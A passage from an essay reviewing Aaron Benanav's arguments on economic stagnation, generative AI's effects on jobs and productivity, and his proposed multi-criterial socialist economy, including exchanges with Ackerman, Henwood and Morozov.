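Benanav gave a fuller answer in *We’re All Stagnationists Now* (2023), a reply to Seth Ackerman's attack on Brenner's theory in *Jacobin*. Ackerman had placed Brenner among the last believers in an old Marxist doctrine that the rate of profit must fall in the long run. Benanav and Ackerman also debated on Doug Henwood's radio programme, and *Jacobin* published the debate as *Is Capitalism Terminally Ill?* (2023).

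Benanav says Ackerman places Brenner in the wrong tradition. Benanav reads Brenner as a theorist of "long waves", decades of fast growth followed by decades of slow growth, who "stumbled onto a theory of secular stagnation" when the slow period did not end. In his essay, which also appeared in Swedish as *Vi är alla stagnationsteoretiker nu* (2023), Benanav admits that the length of the downturn is a puzzle for Brenner.

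Ackerman had asked why too many factories should slow down an entire economy, since cheap manufactured goods should benefit the businesses that buy them. Benanav agrees that they did, but says service firms could do little with the advantage because they had so few ways to become more efficient. In his revised account, overcapacity may have started the slowdown, and the shift to services keeps it going. This supplies the structural reason that Balakrishnan had missed, and it moves Benanav closer to mainstream economists such as Dietrich Vollrath. Benanav accepts that if the problem is that services are hard to improve, a socialist economy would face it too. He thinks such an economy would cope better, because it would use its slow growth to provide public services and free time instead of wealth for a few.

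Henwood raised the more familiar objection that 1950–73 was exceptional. Recent American growth is not very different from growth in the late 19th century, so perhaps capitalism has simply returned to normal. Benanav largely concedes the comparison of growth rates over the whole period, though he told Finn that growth since 2000 has been slower than before the golden age. His main answer is that "normal" capitalism produced mass poverty and fierce class conflict. He had also argued in the 2019 article that many families then still grew much of their own food, whereas far more people now depend on finding paid work. This is a reasonable defence of his concern about jobs, but it partly abandons his claim that today's growth is abnormally low.

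Finn asked him whether new industrial countries were also new customers, since Germany, for example, sells a great deal to China. Benanav agreed, but said that growth had still slowed across the rich countries. The world figures support him, because they include what China bought as well as what it sold.

In *Le capitalisme est-il en phase terminale ?*, the French journal Contretemps translated the exchange, in which Ackerman's best argument concerned employment. Like Benanav, he split economic growth into growth in employment and growth in output per worker. If growth slows because people can't find jobs, he said, that is plain waste and a failure of the system. But American employment in 2023 was very high. Productivity growth had slowed instead, in a country where income per person was already about three times its level in the early 1960s. Even if productivity grew by only 1.2 per cent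 a year, a gloomy forecast, income per person would double in about sixty years. Ackerman considered the productivity slowdown one of capitalism's lesser failings.

Benanav answered that high employment might be temporary and was certainly not typical of the previous forty years. He also argued that slow growth hurts more in an unequal society, because owners had protected their own incomes by holding down wages and making jobs less secure. This fits his view that the job shortage takes the form of bad work. But he calculates job growth by subtracting productivity growth from output growth, so slow productivity growth leaves more jobs for any given growth in output. An economy held back by inefficient services could have both stagnant pay and plenty of vacancies, so his revised theory explains poor wages more easily than a shortage of jobs.

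## What does he say about generative AI, and what economy does he propose?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, two years after Benanav told an interviewer that a breakthrough could come at any time. He did not think ChatGPT was that breakthrough. He first said so in a *New Statesman* essay in 2023 and returned to the subject in June 2025, in a preface to the Brazilian edition of *Automation and the Future of Work*. Verso posted the preface as *Is the AI Bubble About to Burst?* (2025). Its claims about forecasts, technology, jobs, productivity and investment are largely independent of one another, and some have held up much better than others.

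### Forecasts and capabilities

Benanav starts with a 2023 study by researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania which, in his summary, found 49 per cent of workers' tasks exposed to language models. He regards it as an update of Frey and Osborne's work and criticises both for relying on experts' guesses about whether a machine could do each task, without examining real workplaces. If enough of a job's tasks qualified, usually more than half, the forecasters counted the whole job as likely to disappear. By 2020, employment had grown in most of the occupations forecasters had thought most vulnerable, such as driving and food preparation, partly because automation was expensive. Programming and maintaining an industrial robot typically costs three times as much as the robot, so only large firms making standardised goods could justify buying many.

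This criticism fits Frey and Osborne better than the 2023 study, *GPTs are GPTs*. In it, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues called a task "exposed" if a language model could at least halve the time it takes. They relied on judgements, some made by GPT-4, about written task descriptions, but they did not predict that exposed jobs would disappear.

His technical claims have held up worst. Drawing on the AI researcher François Chollet, he wrote that neural networks generalise poorly beyond their training data and fail at basic reasoning. He thought they were good mainly at average writing and simple code, which is why students use them to cheat. In *A Real Political Economy of Technology*, a later essay in The Ideas Letter, he added that AI agents, systems that plan and carry out long tasks by themselves, "remain undelivered".

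These claims are now out of date. His claim about agents was already doubtful when he made it, because Anthropic had made Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, generally available in May 2025. In December 2026, Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that subscribers paying $20 a month could use OpenAI agents that browse the web, send email and buy things. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested agents on real freelance projects for their *Remote Labor Index*, which measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Agents still fail most of these projects, but they exist and are improving quickly.

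The claim about basic reasoning has also proved wrong. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, its model found the central algorithm without human input. Benanav was right that these systems learn from far more examples than a person needs, but this has limited them much less than he expected.

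He also wrote that AI lacks the rapid fall in costs that has made solar power and batteries so promising. But Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model as good as the original ChatGPT fell more than 280-fold in about two years. His argument about energy is stronger, since cheaper models don't reduce electricity use if people run them far more often.

### Worse jobs or fewer jobs?

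Benanav expects generative AI to make work worse without eliminating it. He cites Uber as a precedent, because its drivers follow satellite navigation, whereas taxi drivers once needed to know the city. He also cites long-distance lorry driving. Managers who can't see how hard somebody is working may have to pay more than the going rate to encourage effort, which economists call an "efficiency wage". Electronic tracking allowed haulage firms to cut that premium. He thinks generative AI could do something similar elsewhere, by sifting surveillance data to evaluate workers. The mechanism is plausible, but he offers no measurements of generative AI having this effect.

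His argument about deskilling relies on early findings that AI helps lower-skilled workers most. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer-support workers whose employer introduced an AI assistant. Workers using the assistant solved 14 per cent more problems an hour on average, and novice and less skilled workers solved 34 per cent more. But workers kept some of the improvement when the assistant was unavailable, which suggests that they had learned from it. The larger gains among less skilled workers could therefore reflect learning as well as deskilling.

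The best evidence of lost jobs concerns young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson and his Stanford colleagues Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used monthly records of millions of workers from ADP, a large American payroll company. They compared age groups and occupations within the same firms, so that a bad year for a firm would not be mistaken for an effect of AI. The first version, from August 2025, found that since late 2022 employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. This is awkward for Benanav, who expected jobs to change from within and survive. It is more awkward because one of the study's measures of exposure came from Eloundou and colleagues, whose scores he had dismissed as guesses.

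Studies of broader groups found little effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and matched the answers to official records. They ruled out average effects larger than 1 per cent on earnings or hours. In October 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption to the American labour market as a whole.

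Both sets of results could be right, because young people in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce. The results also concern much weaker tools than those now on sale, so they are a poor guide to the next few years. The outcome could be worse, even by Benanav's own arithmetic. If AI makes accountants 10 per cent more productive and clients buy only 5 per cent more accountancy, roughly 5 per cent of the jobs will go. He has long assumed that services are hard to make more productive. If that stops being true, technology will explain much more of the shortage of jobs than he has allowed.

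### Productivity and the bubble

Benanav's claim about productivity has held up best. He describes generative AI as an attempt at a "services revolution", which would speed up growth in healthcare, education and retail. He argues that for the investment to pay off, American productivity would have to rise at rates last seen when Japan and China were catching up with richer countries. He borrows a test from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who said a transformative technology ought to show up as faster global economic growth.

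Productivity gains from generative AI have barely shown up so far. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent including the stock market boom. These effects come mostly from spending on AI rather than using it. Furman called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". But businesses can take years to reorganise around a new technology, so weak gains in 2026 do not rule out large ones later.

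Benanav also predicted that the AI bubble would "inevitably burst". By early December 2026 it had not, but some of OpenAI's numbers were worrying. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026), the company's third-quarter revenue was almost three times what it had been a year earlier, but it made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Fortune reported in December that its annualised revenue had hardly moved for two months, though OpenAI said it was growing rapidly. Benanav's prediction is hard to disprove because he gave no date. We would also learn little from a crash about whether the technology works, since, as he notes, railways, electricity and the internet all went through booms and crashes.

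### An economy with several goals

Benanav thinks that technology develops where investors put money, and that under capitalism a small group of investors and executives chooses where it goes, mostly by expected profit. He would like investment to favour clean energy over generative AI. More broadly, he proposes changing who makes these decisions.

Benanav set out his proposed economy in two *New Left Review* essays in 2025, both titled "Beyond Capitalism". In the first, published in Spanish as *Más allá del capitalismo—1* (2025), he gives profit-seeking considerable credit. Average real incomes in the richest countries have risen about twentyfold since the 1820s. But he thinks a single measure of success is a poor guide for a slow-growing society worried about the climate and the care of its old people. Maximising output, as Soviet planners tried to do, has the same defect. He proposes a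 *multi-criterial economy*, in which investment would depend on several values.

Benanav takes the idea that these values have no common unit from Otto Neurath, a Viennese philosopher and economist of the early 20th century. Imagine a bus company with three plans. The first cuts pollution most, the second gives drivers the best shifts, and the third costs more than either and does worse on both pollution and shifts. The third plan is easy to reject, but no one can calculate which of the other two is better, because that depends on how much people care about clean air and drivers' lives. Benanav concludes that such choices are political and that people should make them democratically.

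The second essay, titled *Más allá del capitalismo—2* in Spanish (2025), describes the institutions. People would receive *credits* from a basic income and from work, and spend them on things like clothes and restaurant meals. Housing, health care, education and much else would be public services. Firms would use a separate currency, *points*, to pay for labour, rent and supplies.

Spent credits would disappear, but the spending would determine the budgets of firms that sell to consumers. If customers spent 2 per cent of all credits at one chain of bakeries, the chain would receive 2 per cent of the points set aside for consumer goods. Schools and clinics would receive points according to the number of people they serve. Points would expire after a while, and a bakery could not save them, pay them to its workers or use them to open more branches. Wages would come from "Technical Associations",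 a cross between trade unions and professional guilds. The bakery would have to stay within its budget but would gain nothing by running a surplus, so it could choose a less polluting oven or easier shifts.

A well-known drawback of expiring budgets is that people rush to spend what is left before the deadline. Benanav wants firms to use their whole budgets, and relies on evaluation committees, chosen by lot from workers, customers and others affected, to catch waste. Firms would still compete, because a bakery that lost customers would lose points. He accepts this because he wants firms to keep learning from markets what people like.

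New branches and factories would need money from an *investment board*. Each sector would have its own board, made up of elected representatives of workers, consumers and communities, along with technical experts. Voters would decide how many points to set aside for investment (15 per cent of the total in one of his illustrations), and nobody would earn a financial return on it. The boards would choose among firms' proposals and could also create or close firms.

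A public database would record spending and link it to information about pollution, working conditions and well-being. A neighbourhood group could ask it what would happen if the city built denser housing. Benanav originally called it the Data Matrix. In August 2026 he told Elvander in *Jacobin* that he had dropped this "science-fictional" name for "common ledger", because the old one suggested a computer running the economy, whereas the ledger would only inform decisions.

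### Morozov's objection

Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and politics, uses AI as an example to attack Benanav's whole design in *Socialism After AI*, published in The Ideas Letter. He argues that people find out what AI is for only by using it, and that using it changes what they want. Nobody voted to make talking to chatbots part of everyday life, or worked out beforehand what it would mean for teaching or intimacy. If people's values are still forming as they use a technology, a board can't use those values to steer it from outside. Morozov imagines a board ordering fair, private, energy-saving AI and getting a product that still feels as if strangers designed it without consulting anyone. He would rather have many cities, cooperatives and movements build their own systems, with substantial resources, and drop the ones they don't like.

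Benanav replied that resources are scarce. In his system, a school could try out existing AI tools from its ordinary budget without asking anyone. But suppose it wanted a new application built around the district's curriculum, with the hardware and technical staff to run it everywhere. If that cost 20 to 30 million points, and the education sector had an investment budget of 100 million that year, the project would take up to 30 per cent of that budget. Somebody would have to decide which other projects had to wait, and Benanav said Morozov never explains who.

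He also said that boards would not need to settle their values before choosing between actual projects. People would revise their priorities after seeing the results. He pointed out that people also have to decide whether to have a child or move to another country, even though doing so changes what they want.

In *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, Morozov replied that Benanav had refuted claims he had never made. Morozov had written that the values in Benanav's proposal evolve, and could quote himself saying so. His objection was that the proposal causes alienation, by which he meant that values lose their hold on people as they pass from civic groups to a board, then to a firm and then to the user. He also thought efficiency would gradually return as a criterion. Firms would have fixed budgets and could lose their independence if they repeatedly failed to meet the required standards, so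 even care would first have to be justified as an item in the accounts.

Morozov's more damaging criticism is that Benanav gives people too little reason to want this system. He argues that capitalism offers people the feeling of making something new, which someone building a program with Claude Code gets while doing serious work, whereas Benanav's system offers them meetings. Morozov suspects most people would rather colonise Mars than debate which lights to switch off.

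Benanav's argument about allocation is stronger than Morozov's. Morozov wants experiments at scale, which cost a lot, and he openly declines to design a mechanism for choosing among them. He says he eventually solved many such design puzzles but found that the answers mattered less than he had hoped. But people may not want to live under a mechanism just because it works, and in his reply Benanav gives little reason why they would, beyond the appeal of having a say.

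### Getting there, and keeping markets

Morozov also complained that Benanav did not explain how to reach the economy he proposed. Benanav offered an explanation in May 2026 in *Beyond capitalism: from design to implementation*, a report for the British research organisation Autonomy. He argues that the economy could change through a series of major institutional reforms, each shifting the balance of power enough to make the next one possible. In 2020 he had objected to basic income on the grounds that businesses expecting lower profits can stop investing, and any gradual transition has to overcome the same obstacle. The early reforms would be the most exposed to it, because private investors would still control most of the money.

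There are small signs that people are trying to organise around the idea. In its notes to a recorded discussion of the second essay, ZNetwork invites listeners to join a mailing list for a "Movement for Multi-Dimensional Economics".

Benanav has moved a long way from "Misery and Debt". In the *Jacobin* interview, he said his new work grew out of his experience with *Endnotes*, and he still shares its view of capitalism as a society that values everything in money and tries to make the sums grow. But the group, like many Marxists, thought it unimportant to say what should replace capitalism. Once he took that question seriously, he concluded that spontaneous action from below could not carry out the change and that society as a whole would have to decide on it.

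He called his support for markets his most controversial conclusion from a Marxist point of view. Communisation would abolish money at once, whereas Benanav would have two kinds of money. He told Elvander that markets existed for thousands of years before capitalism and that Marxists were wrong to equate buying and selling with investing for profit. He wants to keep buying and selling because it lets firms change suppliers and try things without permission, which Soviet factories could rarely do.

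He does not reject Soviet planning altogether. The five-year plan showed that a country could choose a direction and move many industries towards it together, and he thinks this approach would help with a task like electrification. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China later did better by combining coordinated investment with markets. He takes the idea of public control over investment from the British reformer William Beveridge, but would raise the publicly controlled share from the 75 per cent Beveridge envisaged to 100 per cent.

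He also rejects the view of some older socialists that serious political disagreement would end with capitalism. August Bebel, a founder of German social democracy, thought personal and social interests would come to coincide. Benanav expects people to keep disagreeing about how to live, and wants institutions that let them argue and still get things built. Marx refused to write recipes for the "cookshops of the future". Benanav says he is designing only the cookshop, and that its users can fight over the recipes.
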